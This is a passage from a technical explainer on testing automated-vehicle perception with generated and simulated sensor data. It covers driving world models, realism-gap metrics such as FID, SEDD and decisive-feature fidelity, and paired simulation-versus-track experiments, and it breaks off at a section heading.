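NVIDIA has published the most data of the three. It trained its general-purpose Cosmos 3 model on nearly a billion images and 400 million real and synthetic videos, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). NVIDIA says the model leads several rankings for generated video, including Physics-IQ, but these test video in general, not driving sensors.

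OmniDreams builds on an earlier Cosmos model, and its tests are more relevant. NVIDIA ran a standard vehicle detector on generated frames and scored the results against the boxes in the layout. The detector scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison has no score for real frames, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the images and how much from the detector. A faster image decoder made the videos much less realistic by FVD (45.4 instead of 24.8) but lowered the detection score only to 0.376, so visual realism is evidently different from usefulness to a detector.

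NVIDIA also ran four driving systems on 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with its reconstruction renderer, NuRec. The systems ranked in the same order by total incidents with both renderers. The agreement is useful evidence, but the ranking was fairly easy to predict because three of the four were the same system with four, two and one cameras. It is also weak evidence about absolute failure rates, since the two renderers may share an error. NVIDIA treats NuRec as a stand-in for the original recording, so the test doesn't compare OmniDreams with real driving.

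### From a traffic conflict to a camera video

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TeraSim-World*, link a traffic simulator to a video model so that a tester can generate a dangerous event almost anywhere in the world. One of their examples takes place in a narrow alley in Paris, where a pedestrian suddenly crosses between two vehicles. The pipeline runs as follows:

1. The tester enters the coordinates, and the program downloads the road map from OpenStreetMap.
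2. It retrieves the current traffic speed v and the free-flow speed v_f, and estimates how crowded the road is. In the simplest traffic model, the density is k = k_jam(1 − v/v_f), where k_jam is the density of stationary traffic. If cars do 20 km/h on a street where they could do 50, the density is 60% of a standstill.
3. A traffic simulator moves the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It adds a conflict, such as a person stepping out, when certain conditions hold, and uses crash statistics to control how often this happens.
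4. The program fetches Street View images of the place, and GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, describes the buildings and plants. It leaves out the traffic in the photographs, which would conflict with the simulated traffic.
5. The program draws the lanes and a box for every road user as six cameras on the car would see them.
6. Cosmos-Drive, a driving version of an earlier Cosmos model, turns the boxes and the description into a front-camera video of 120 frames, which lasts 5 s. It then uses this video to generate all six views, for 57 frames or about 2.4 s.

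If a child steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car reaches the child in 1.4 s, so even the shorter video could contain the critical part of the event. But the clips are open-loop tests, and Wang and colleagues leave closed-loop testing and other sensors to future work.

The box in step 5 gives the pedestrian's position, size and direction, but not the legs, the coat or whether the person is looking at the car, so the video model has to invent these details. Wang and colleagues present examples in which the vehicles closely follow the simulated paths, but they don't measure how often a road user is missing or out of place.

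The video can also hide mistakes made by the traffic simulator. The simulator is an extension of TeraSim, and Cui and colleagues found many artefacts in TeraSim's events using WM-Cov. A car that jumps sideways looks suspicious when it is shown as a moving box, but an engineer may miss the error once a video model has smoothed the jump into a convincing swerve.

### When the picture contradicts the label

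In a physics-based simulator, the same data produce the image and the label. With a generative model, the layout supplies the label and the model produces the image separately, so the two can disagree. Suppose the layout puts a child 20 m ahead:

| The image shows | The detector reports | The test records | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child | No child | A miss | A correct result |
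| The child 3 m to the left | The child 3 m to the left | A miss and a false detection | A correct result |
| The child and an extra adult | Both people | A false detection | A correct result |
| A blur where the child should be | No child | A miss | Unclear |

Smaller errors matter too. If the model draws the child 36 pixels high instead of 32, a detector that estimates distance from height will place the child at 17.8 m instead of 20 m. A test with a tolerance of 2 m would count that as a miss.

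The effect on a failure rate can be large. If the model leaves the child out of a fraction g of the images, and the detector really misses a fraction m of the children that do appear, the test reports a miss rate of

g + (1 − g)m.

With g = 5% and m = 2%, the child is missing from 50 of 1,000 images, and the detector misses the child in 19 of the other 950. The measured miss rate is therefore 6.9%, more than three times the true rate. In a closed-loop test, the simulator can also record a collision with a child who was never in the picture, because it checks for collisions using the box.

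World models are attractive because they can generate unusual objects, but these objects are the hardest to label. NVIDIA's researchers tried adding an object, such as an animal, to the first frame of an OmniDreams run. The layout had no box for the object, and this conflict between the layout and the frame caused visual errors. They then trained a version with some of the moving boxes removed at random, so that it learned to continue an object's movement from the images alone. The added object now moves more naturally, but it still has no box marking its position, so someone has to label every frame afterwards.

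### Filtering out bad images

Baresi and colleagues check their images automatically. A segmentation network marks the road in the original and edited images, and a filter discards the edit if the two road shapes differ too much. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the editing method, and inpainting produced the highest share. The filter wrongly accepted as few as 3% and wrongly discarded 18%.

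Suppose these are the error rates for invalid and valid images respectively. Of 1,000 images from the worst method, 480 are invalid, and about 14 of those pass the filter. About 426 of the 520 valid images also pass. About 3% of the accepted images are therefore invalid, or roughly three frames in a five-second video at 20 frames a second. That may be tolerable for a lane-keeping test, but the filter checks only the shape of the road and would accept an image in which the child had vanished from the pavement.

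Using a second detector to discard any image in which it can't find the child can do more harm than having no filter. In the example above, the system under test really misses 19 of the 950 children who appear. Those are probably the darkest and blurriest ones, so the second detector may well miss 15 of them too. The filter would then remove those 15 images along with the 50 empty ones, leaving 4 misses in 935 images. The reported miss rate would fall to 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate, because the filter would remove the hard cases the test was meant to find. People should check at least a sample of the rejected images.

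An image generated from text alone has no layout to compare it with, so any labels have to come from people or from another detector. A detector would again tend to miss the children who are hard to detect.

### Good-looking video that fails as data

The *WorldLens* benchmark (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public comparison of driving world models. Its 24 measures fall into five groups: the quality of the video, whether a consistent 3D scene can be fitted to it, how driving systems behave in the generated world, how well existing perception models work on that world, and how people rate it.

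The table compares six models on four of these measures. Object realism is how confident classifiers trained on real images are, on average, that each object is what it should be. The detection and tracking scores come from perception models trained on real data. The last row shows what Liang and colleagues call the empirical maximum, presumably the result for real video.

| Model | FVD (lower is better) | Object realism | 3D detection | 3D tracking |
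|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDrive | 222 | 28% | 22% | 8% |
| DreamForge | 190 | 32% | 27% | 10% |
| X-Scene | 180 | 27% | 30% | 9% |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 127 | 27% | 31% | 13% |
| OpenDWM | 90 | 36% | 22% | 7% |
| DiST-4D | 58 | 30% | 33% | 15% |
| Empirical maximum | – | 60% | 45% | 36% |

OpenDWM generates the most realistic objects, and people rated it highest for realism, but it came last in both detection and tracking. A team choosing a generator by appearance would have picked OpenDWM, even though a detector scores only about half the maximum on its output. On DiST-4D, which generates depth as well as colour, the detector scores about three quarters of the maximum. DiST-4D and DriveDreamer-2 both have an advantage because they receive some real frames as input.

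Geometric errors in a generated video become visible when a program fits a 3D scene to it and moves the camera sideways. The scenes from MagicDrive and DreamForge were full of floating fragments, although single frames can look fine. Such inconsistencies could make a child 20 m away appear to a detector that judges distance to be at 17 m, then at 20 m again.

Raters gave the videos average scores of about 2 to 3 out of 10, and the best score for physical plausibility was 2.58. Their instructions were to mark down objects that jumped from place to place or passed through one another, and road users that behaved dangerously or unpredictably. This last criterion needs care in a safety test, because the tester may have deliberately requested dangerous behavior, such as a child running into the road.

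In the driving tests, when a planner only proposed paths for generated video, its safety and comfort scores were 71% to 79%. When it drove in the generated world, it completed only 7% to 14% of its route before crashing, leaving the road or running out of time. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the generated data. The planner is also partly responsible, because UniAD and VAD, the two systems the benchmark uses to test planning, also crashed often in reconstructed scenes. There is no route-completion score for real video to separate the two causes. Still, the result supports the warning in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) that better-looking video does not necessarily lead to safer closed-loop driving.

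These models are mostly academic systems from 2023 to 2025. The WorldLens results do not include GAIA-3, OmniDreams or Waymo's model, which may well do better.

### Can a model generate what no fleet has recorded?

Waymo argues that Genie 3's broad training lets it simulate events that Waymo's cars have never encountered. This is partly plausible for camera images. Online videos show elephants, for example, from many angles, in rain and at dusk, so a model trained on them should generate better images of elephants than one trained only on traffic. The WorldLens results give some support to varied training, since OpenDWM, which was trained on several large datasets, produced better-looking video than most models trained on one.

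But OpenDWM also did worst in detection, and Liang and colleagues suspect that its broad training made its images fit the benchmark's cameras less well. One model can't confirm this explanation, because OpenDWM also differs from the others in design. Its result does show why a convincing image of an elephant is not enough to test a detector. Online videos come from phones and film cameras whose software has already brightened, sharpened and compressed them. A detector's response to a black coat at dusk may depend on the noise of one sensor, which the generative model can learn only from that sensor's recordings.

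The argument is much weaker for lidar. Ordinary video contains no laser echoes, so Waymo has to train the model on its own lidar recordings, which contain no tornadoes. The model can probably infer an elephant's shape from video and place the lidar points accordingly, but it has far less evidence of how strongly wet elephant skin reflects infrared light. A tornado is harder still because flying dust weakens the beam and returns false echoes. Floodwater can also reflect the beam away like a mirror. A physics-based simulator would need measured values for these effects. A world model will produce a complete and tidy point cloud without them, and the output doesn't show which parts are guesses.

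NVIDIA's held-out clips don't test whether the model can generate unfamiliar conditions either. They include rain, snow, construction zones and accident scenes, but the training data cover such conditions too. A stricter test would remove every snowy recording from both the general and the driving data, train the model, and compare the snow scenes it generates with the removed recordings. Removing them from the general data would be expensive, perhaps too expensive for anyone but the model's developer.

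Generated scenes are easier to check when engineers can record a real equivalent. An engineer could park a sensor-equipped car at a zoo, record an elephant at several distances, and run the detector on both the real and the generated data. Nobody can arrange the same comparison for a tornado, so a detector's success on a generated tornado is weak evidence that it would work on a real one. A failure is more useful because it gives engineers a specific problem to investigate, such as whether the software misclassifies airborne dust as a wall.

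## Measuring the gap between synthetic and real sensor data

The realism gap is the difference between synthetic data, or simulated behaviour, and its real counterpart. Its causes include evenly spaced lidar beams and generated streets where a child is missing. To quantify the gap, engineers have to choose whether to compare the images, the detector's response to them, or only the errors that could lead to a crash, and a simulator can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

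### Comparing pixels

The most direct method takes a real and a synthetic image of the same scene and compares them pixel by pixel. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared brightness differences. The peak signal-to-noise ratio converts it to decibels, where higher is better:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

Mean squared error (MSE) and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) can rate a synthetic image that omits a child above one that is slightly too bright. Suppose a synthetic image of 1,280 × 720 pixels matches a photograph perfectly, except that it is missing a child in a black coat who stands in front of a wall 20 m away. The child covers about 384 of the photograph's 921,600 pixels. If the coat has a brightness of 20 and the wall 120, the MSE is 100² × 384 / 921,600, or about 4.2, and the PSNR is 42 dB. If the image instead includes the child but is five brightness levels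 too bright throughout, the MSE is 25 and the PSNR is 34 dB, which are both worse scores.

Two other common measures are closer to how people judge similarity. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images. But both average over the whole image, so a child 20 m away has little influence on them either. A team could compare only the pixels around the child, which would at least reveal that the child is missing.

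All these measures need a real image of the same scene. Virtual KITTI supplies such pairs because it recreates in a game engine five drives from KITTI, a well-known dataset of real driving recordings, but most synthetic scenes have no real counterpart. Some quality scores don't need a real image, but they measure clarity rather than realism. The NIMA score, for example, was higher for Virtual KITTI (4.56) than for the real KITTI images (3.73).

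### Comparing sets of images

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) needs a collection of real images, but not a match for each synthetic one. A network trained on everyday photographs turns every image into a list of features. If μ is the average list and Σ describes how the features vary together,

FID = |μᵣ − μₛ|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½),

where r stands for real, s for synthetic, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. FVD, the score for generated driving videos in the previous section, applies the same idea to video.

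Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) combines differences in what scenes contain and how they look into a single score. A flawless simulation of motorways might therefore score worse against real images of city streets than a crude simulation of those streets would. FID also describes a whole set of images, so it can't identify the few that are missing a child they should contain.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap*, tried to take content out of the comparison. Their measure is called style embedding distribution discrepancy, or SEDD. It uses an early layer of an image network, which responds mostly to simple properties such as edges and colours. For each pair of features i and j, a program multiplies their responses F at every point of the image and adds up the products:

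Gᵢⱼ = Σ Fᵢ(h, w) · Fⱼ(h, w).

If one feature responds 2, 0 and 1 at three points and another responds 3, 1 and 0, the result is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 6. Rearranging the three points doesn't change the result, so G records which features occur together but not where. A second network compresses G to 64 numbers. It was trained to place images from all the real datasets close together and images from each synthetic dataset in a separate group.

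SEDD comes in two versions. SEDD₁ is the distance between the average real and the average synthetic image in this 64-number space. SEDD₂ also takes account of how the images spread around their averages:

SEDD₂ = mean k(real, real) + mean k(synthetic, synthetic) − 2 · mean k(real, synthetic),

where k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²) is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. Lower scores are better in both versions.

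| Images | Type | SEDD₁ | SEDD₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Real | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| Cityscapes | Real | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| nuScenes | Real | 0.143 | 0.197 |
| CARLA, altered to look like Cityscapes | Synthetic | 0.135 | 0.170 |
| CARLA, altered to look like KITTI | Synthetic | 0.172 | 0.158 |
| CARLA, unaltered | Synthetic | 0.193 | 0.307 |
| SHIFT (made with CARLA) | Synthetic | 0.210 | 0.275 |
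| Virtual KITTI 2 | Synthetic | 0.275 | 0.406 |
| Virtual KITTI | Synthetic | 0.316 | 0.494 |

The ranking is mostly sensible. Virtual KITTI 2, which has better graphics, ranks closer to reality than the original, even though the training included no labels for which was better. But the altered CARLA images beat nuScenes, which consists of real photographs, with one version ahead on both scores and the other only on SEDD₂. This is probably because KITTI and Cityscapes were the only real datasets used in training, so SEDD partly measures resemblance to those two. The training also pushed both versions of Virtual KITTI away from the real images, but not SHIFT, so comparing SHIFT with them is unfair.

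SEDD takes little enough computation to use for trying out rendering settings before a large production run. It is weak evidence of how a detector will perform, because Yao and colleagues ran no detector, and because SEDD ignores positions and so will hardly change if the child is in the wrong place. They also removed the night images from nuScenes and SHIFT and name extreme lighting as a weakness, so the measure is least proven in the conditions of the child example.

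### Comparing the detector's responses

None of these measures involves the system under test. How noticeable a difference is to a person does not reliably indicate whether it will change a detector's output. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) therefore defines four kinds of fidelity, three of which depend on the detector.

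All four kinds of fidelity concern a single synthetic image xₛ, generated from a scenario description. Let R be the set of all real images that fit the same description, f(x) the detector's output for image x, and fˡ(x) the responses of its internal layer l. D is a distance and ε a tolerance, which can differ from row to row. The synthetic image has a given kind of fidelity if at least one real image x in R satisfies the condition for that kind.

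| Fidelity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Input value | D(xₛ, x) ≤ ε |
| Latent feature | D(fˡ(xₛ), fˡ(x)) ≤ ε for every chosen layer l |
| Output value | D(f(xₛ), f(x)) ≤ ε |
| Safety-aware | f(xₛ) and f(x) agree on everything relevant to safety |

A close match between synthetic and real images (input fidelity) guarantees a close match between the detector's outputs (output fidelity) only if the detector is robust enough. If no change smaller than r to a synthetic image can move the output by more than the tolerance, then a matching real image that differs from it by less than r must produce an output within that tolerance. Neural networks often lack this robustness, so a photorealistic image can still produce a different detection from the photograph it resembles.

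Latent features can differ between synthetic and real data even when the final outputs match. But a large difference in the features may have no effect on the output, and later layers may amplify a small one until the model fails to detect a child, so similar features don't guarantee similar outputs.

Output fidelity is closer to what a tester needs, but a small difference in output can still determine whether the planner receives a detection. Suppose the detector passes an object to the planner only if its confidence is at least 0.50. If it scores a child 0.52 in a photograph and 0.48 in the matching synthetic image, the scores differ by only 0.04, but the planner receives the detection only for the photograph. Scores of 0.95 and 0.70 differ by 0.25, but the planner receives the detection in both cases.

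### A near car and a distant car

Safety-aware fidelity ignores differences that can't cause harm. Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with an emergency-braking system and a scene description that contains rain, a car close ahead and another far away. The detector reports cars but not rain. In this example, only a mistake about the near car is a safety concern.

Suppose a real image and its synthetic counterpart both show a near car and a distant one. If the detector misses both cars in the real image but only the distant one in the synthetic image, the safety results differ, because the system would fail to brake on the road but not in the simulator. If it finds both cars in the real image and still misses the distant one in the synthetic image, the outputs differ but the safety results agree, because the system would brake for the near car either way. A developer therefore doesn't need to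 spend months perfecting the outlines of cars 200 m away in slow traffic.

Which objects count as distant depends on the car's speed. At 50 km/h, a stationary car 100 m ahead is no immediate concern, because the car under test can brake to a stop in 12 m. At 130 km/h it needs about 81 m to stop, which leaves half a second to detect the obstacle and start braking.

In their experiment, Cheng and colleagues used a simpler rule, ignoring every object below a certain size in the image. They admit that this is no substitute for a safety analysis. The rule would be particularly risky for the child because, on the camera assumed in the child example, a child 20 m away covers about as many pixels as a car 45 m away. A threshold that removed cars beyond 45 m would therefore remove the child too. A rule based on the time left to brake would keep the child and could still drop the distant cars.

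### Does a clean synthetic result mean the car is safe?

Cheng and colleagues want safety-aware fidelity to mean that failures on synthetic images point to failures on the road, and that the absence of failures "can provide a strong safety guarantee in real-world behavior". Their definition does not support the second claim, because it requires only one real image with the same safety result.

Suppose 100 real photographs fit the description "child 20 m ahead, dusk, rain, black coat", and the detector misses the child in 20 of them. A synthetic image fitting the same description is faithful by the definition whether the detector finds the child, as it does in 80 of the photographs, or misses the child, as it does in the other 20. A successful detection in the synthetic image therefore gives no information about the 20 failures.

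A guarantee would need the result to hold for every real image in the set, and nobody can check them all. A single matching photograph is very little evidence. By the formula for failure-free miles, one success rules out only miss rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

Cheng and colleagues describe using a limited photo collection as conservative, because a matching image may exist that nobody recorded. This is true under their definition, since adding a photograph can only improve the score. But a safety guarantee based on a limited collection may be too optimistic, because the detector may fail on a missing image.

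A more detailed description would help somewhat. If the 20 failures all happened in the heaviest rain, a description that specified the rain intensity would separate them from the rest. A better requirement would compare rates. If the detector misses the child in 20% of the real images, it should also miss the child in about 20% of the synthetic ones. Testers can't compare rates for cases that nobody can stage, so they have to assume that fidelity measured in ordinary scenes carries over to dangerous ones. Cheng and colleagues state this assumption and leave testing it to later work.

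### An experiment with 90 photographs

To test their measure, Cheng and colleagues made three synthetic versions of each of 90 KITTI photographs. One was the photograph repainted in the style of CARLA, and the other two came from an image generator guided by the photograph's edges or by its depth map. Because the synthetic images were made from photographs, each pair showed the same scene, but the experiment didn't test images rendered by CARLA itself.

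The researchers ran three ready-made detectors on every pair and counted the large objects that a detector found in one image but missed in the other. They then tried to reduce this number by calibration, which means adjusting the generator until its images produce more realistic results. Their calibrator was a simple filter that changed the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the finished image. The filter could multiply each of these by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2, which gives 125 combinations. The method needs no access to the generator's internals, so it would also work with a commercial simulator.

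The table gives the number of disagreements across all 90 pairs, first with the best combination and then with the worst.

| Detector | CARLA style | Guided by edges | Guided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

The best combination had 3% to 19% fewer disagreements than the worst. This range overstates the benefit, because a developer would start from the unfiltered images, not from the worst combination. Cheng and colleagues don't report results for the unfiltered images. They also chose the best combination on the same 90 pairs they used to score it, so some of the improvement may be due to chance and would not carry over to new images.

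Changing the generator usually made a much larger difference. With FCOS, the CARLA-style images had fewer than half as many disagreements as the depth-guided ones. Even the best result in the table, 105 disagreements in 90 pairs, is far too many for testers to trust the verdict on any single object.

The best filter also depended on the detector. For the CARLA-style images, agreement was highest for FCOS with 20% more contrast and for SSD300 with 20% less. A team that retrains or replaces its detector would therefore have to recalibrate, and a simulator tuned to one company's detector may be a poor test of another's.

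The totals also combine two kinds of error. An object that the detector finds only in the synthetic image creates false confidence, while one found only in the photograph leads to a false alarm. A filter that removed 20 false alarms and added 5 cases of false confidence would reduce the total by 15 but make the simulator more dangerous to rely on. Reporting the two counts separately, or giving false confidence more weight in the calibration, would prevent this.

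Cheng and colleagues also tried a generator with much looser control. ChatGPT described each photograph in words, and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a new picture from the description. The number and positions of the vehicles no longer matched, so the researchers could not use their preferred method of comparing vehicles one by one. Instead, they compared the rates at which the detector missed nearby objects, which is close to what a safety claim requires.

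### Did the system rely on the same evidence?

A system can give the same output for a real and a synthetic image for different reasons. It might steer left in the real image because of the lane markings and in the synthetic image because of a streak in the sky. If the markings were worn away, it would steer incorrectly on the road but not in the simulator. Measures that compare only outputs can't detect this difference.

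Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, propose a measure of it called decisive-feature fidelity, or DFF. For each image x, a program searches for a slightly altered image x′ that would shift the system's output by a set amount δ. It does so by minimising

(s(x′) − s(x) − δ)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′),

where s is the output reduced to one number, such as the steering value. The first term pushes the output towards its target, the second keeps the alteration small, and TV penalises speckled images. The pixels that had to change most are the ones the system depended on most. Averaging the changes over the colour channels gives an evidence map M(x), which the program reduces to a grid of 16 × 16 cells. DFF is the mean squared difference between the real and the synthetic map over these n = 256 cells:

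DFF = (1/n) · Σₚ (Mₚ(xᵣ) − Mₚ(xₛ))².

A lower DFF means the evidence is more similar. For example, suppose a map has four cells: lane marking, road surface, sky and building. If the real image gives 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0, and the synthetic one gives 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0, some of the evidence has moved from the marking to the sky. DFF is then (0.02² + 0 + 0.02² + 0) / 4 = 0.0002. DFF values have no meaning on their own and are comparable only within one system.

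To check that DFF responds when a system changes the evidence it uses, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of a steering system. One learned to read the steering angle from a small patch added to a corner of the image, and the other had to keep using the road. When the patch showed the correct value, both copies agreed equally well with the original system, so their outputs did not show which one used the patch. But the DFF between the original and the patch-reading copy was 2.1 times as large as that between the original and the other copy. The evidence map also put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance. This is good evidence that the measure works for steering, at least with a crude shortcut. An equivalent test for the two other systems in the study did not work.

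### Ten generators and three systems

The main benchmark used 96 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, taken from three drives. Ten versions of one image generator, each trained with a different objective, produced a synthetic counterpart for every photograph. Safaei and colleagues then tested a system that predicts the steering angle, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. They repeated the analysis on 60 pairs from two other drives, which the generators had not seen in training.

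The table shows the rank correlations of output agreement and appearance with DFF. A good stand-in for DFF would have a correlation close to −1, because images that scored well on it would have a low DFF. Appearance is measured as the SSIM between the generated image and its Virtual KITTI target, not the real photograph.

| System | Output agreement, 96 pairs | Output agreement, 60 new pairs | Appearance, 60 new pairs |
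|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.41 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Most of the correlations are weak, and the one for steering on the main pairs has the wrong sign. LPIPS and a comparison of internal features did no better on those pairs, with no correlation exceeding 0.22 in size. Safaei and colleagues conclude that neither realistic appearance nor matching output shows that a system used the same evidence.

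The conclusion is plausible, but noise in DFF may partly explain the weak correlations, because noise in a measure weakens its correlation with other measures. Safaei and colleagues recalculated the evidence maps for the new pairs with a second, simpler method. The two methods ranked the images similarly for the drivable area, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlations for steering and lane lines were only 0.13 and 0.11, so at least one of the methods is unreliable there. The drivable area is therefore the most trustworthy case, and it is also the one where appearance carried some information.

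The generated images were also poor. On average, the drivable areas found in the real and synthetic images had an overlap score of 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match, and the score for lane lines was 0.12. Three of the ten generators, all tuned for the steering system, produced badly distorted scenes. Leaving them out did not strengthen the correlations, but the benchmark is still weak evidence about generators good enough for safety testing.

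By the researchers' ranking, 426 of 2,880 evaluations (14.8%) combined a convincing appearance and matching output with different evidence. That is only slightly more than the 13.5% expected if the evidence were unrelated to the other two. DFF is more useful for finding individual images to inspect, such as one where the evidence has moved to the sky, than for ranking generators. It takes about a second per image for each system, and the whole benchmark took about 50 minutes on one graphics card.

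Calibration with DFF showed no clear benefit. Nine of the ten generators were trained with an extra objective: three to match the system's outputs, three to match its evidence maps, and three to match both its maps and the types of object they highlighted. None had a significantly better DFF than the plain generator, though a test with only 96 pairs could have missed a small benefit. An earlier paper from the same group did find an improvement, but it adjusted a few of the generator's settings instead of retraining it and used different test data. Safaei and colleagues can't tell which of these changes explains the conflicting results.

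None of the three systems detects people or vehicles, and the coarse grid may make DFF unsuitable for those that appear small in the image. On a 1,280 × 720 image, each cell covers 80 × 45 pixels, about nine times the area of the child at 20 m. If the evidence moved from the child to the wall beside them, it could stay within the same cell and leave DFF unchanged. A team testing pedestrian detection would need a finer grid around the pedestrian and have to show again that DFF works.

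Safaei and colleagues recommend treating a high DFF value as a reason to inspect or reject a synthetic test, but not treating a low value as proof that the test is valid. The same caution would suit the other measures in this section.

### What 235 studies measured

The mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows how researchers use such measures. A database search in May 2026 found 4,195 publications since 2018 on simulation and reality in the testing of automated vehicles. Removing those without verifiable peer review left 3,186. Three reviewers screened these and kept the 235 that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. The reviewers had agreed well on a trial set of ten papers, but usually only one of them screened each paper in the main round, so some classifications may be wrong. The search also left out unpublished industrial work, which may include the best comparisons.

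Perception was the most common subject, with 84 studies dealing with it alone and others combining it with something else. Fifty-six studies covered camera perception, 23 covered lidar and 10 covered radar. The next table shows what the 235 studies measured. A study can appear in more than one row.

| Type of metric | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception results | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
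| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| No metric | 23 |

Among the sensor and perception metrics, detection accuracy appears in 30 studies, FID and its variants in 18, SSIM in 15 and LPIPS in 12. Another 23 studies, about a tenth of the total, use no metric. Some of these demonstrate a simulator or test rig without measuring how closely it matches reality, so a developer can't tell from the paper whether to trust the simulator or rig.

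Only 61 studies used metrics from at least two of the four families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Even these counts overstate how much researchers know about the effects of the gap, because a study can report an image score and a collision rate without testing whether one affects the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe the missing evidence as a chain in which a difference in the sensor data may change how the car behaves, and that change may turn a pass into a fail. Their data don't show how many studies tested these links.

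To test the chain in the child example, an engineer would change one property of the synthetic data at a time, such as the thickness of the rain, and record when the detector first finds the child, when the car brakes and whether it stops in time. Repeating the test on a track, with a dummy and artificial rain, would show whether the simulated changes are realistic. The engineer could then say how large an error in the simulated rain is acceptable, which can't be determined from an FID or SEDD score alone.

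Measures that compare single images also ignore timing. Suppose the detector gives the same result on the real and synthetic versions of a two-second video in 37 of 40 frames. The agreement is 92.5% no matter which three frames differ. If they are the first three in which the child is visible, and the detector misses the child only in the real ones, the real car starts braking 0.15 s later than the simulated one. In the emergency stop from 50 km/h, if the simulated car just manages to stop in time, the real car would hit the child at about 21 km/h.

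## Checking whether simulated failures happen on real vehicles

Even if a detector responds similarly to real and synthetic images, a car that hits a child in a simulator might stop in time on a track, or the reverse. A paired test checks for such differences directly by running the same scenario in simulation and with a real vehicle, then comparing the results.

### How to run a paired test

Suppose a team wants to run the child example both in simulation and on a test track, with a dummy in place of the child. It recreates the track in the simulator, runs the same version of the driving software in both places, and uses the same definition of failure for both, such as touching the dummy.

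Timing is harder to match than scenery. If the dummy starts 0.3 s late, a car at 50 km/h is 4.2 m closer, and the time left to detect the dummy and start braking falls from 0.57 s to 0.27 s. The real car might then hit a dummy that the simulated car avoided, even if the simulated images were perfect. The dummy should start automatically when the car reaches a set position, and the team should log the actual positions of both. It can then enter the logged values in the simulator and rerun the scenario, so that both results refer to the same event.

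Both halves of the test also need to be repeated. If the car hits the dummy in one run out of ten on average, the chance of three runs in a row without a hit is still 0.9³, or about 73%.

Each pair of verdicts goes into one of four cells in a table. In two of the cells, simulation and reality agree. A test that fails in simulation but passes in reality is a false alarm, and one that passes in simulation but fails in reality is false confidence.

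Complete tables of this kind seem rare. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 132 compare simulation with reality directly or in matched scenarios, but only eight report how often the system passed, failed or had to hand over control. Outsiders can seldom work out the missing tables because 188 of the studies release no code, data or other material.

### Seven cases on a test track

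In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont and colleagues tested whether simulated failures also happened with a full-size car on a track. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before stopping, and the length of the hesitation. They simulated 1,294 versions in a digital copy of GoMentum Station, a Californian test site. About 2% were unsafe, meaning the car's centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's centre.

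The team tested seven cases on a real track: two that had failed in simulation, three safe ones close to the failures, and two safe ones well away from them. A motorised platform pulled the dummy. It could not start automatically at a set distance or after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day for setup and another half day for about 25 runs. The table shows the 23 runs the team reported.

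| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 (false alarms) |
| Safe in simulation | 1 (false confidence) | 14 |

So 62.5% of the runs of simulated failures were unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the runs of simulated passes were safe.

"False alarm" is a harsh label for the three runs in the top right cell, because the simulator had found a real danger in both failing cases. One case was unsafe in two of its four track runs and the other in three of four. Even a simulator that perfectly reproduced a 50% failure rate would disagree with the track in half of single-run comparisons. Comparing failure rates for each case would be fairer, but it takes many more than four runs per case.

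The one instance of false confidence came from a case close to the simulated failures. The simulator predicted that the car would pass 5.85 m from the dummy. The car passed at 5.73 m and 6.36 m in two runs, but at 1.94 m in the other. One such run in 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence, even if we treat the runs as independent. The rate also depends on which cases the team picks, and the two cases far from the simulated failures produced no unsafe runs in five.

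This experiment provides little evidence about perception. Fremont and colleagues traced only one of the six unsafe track runs to a perception failure, in which Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. In another run of the same case, they blamed the planner, which kept switching between yielding and overtaking. Even when the simulated and real runs are both unsafe, the two cars may have failed for different reasons, so a team interested in perception should also record the cause of each failure.

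### A small car and 642 laps

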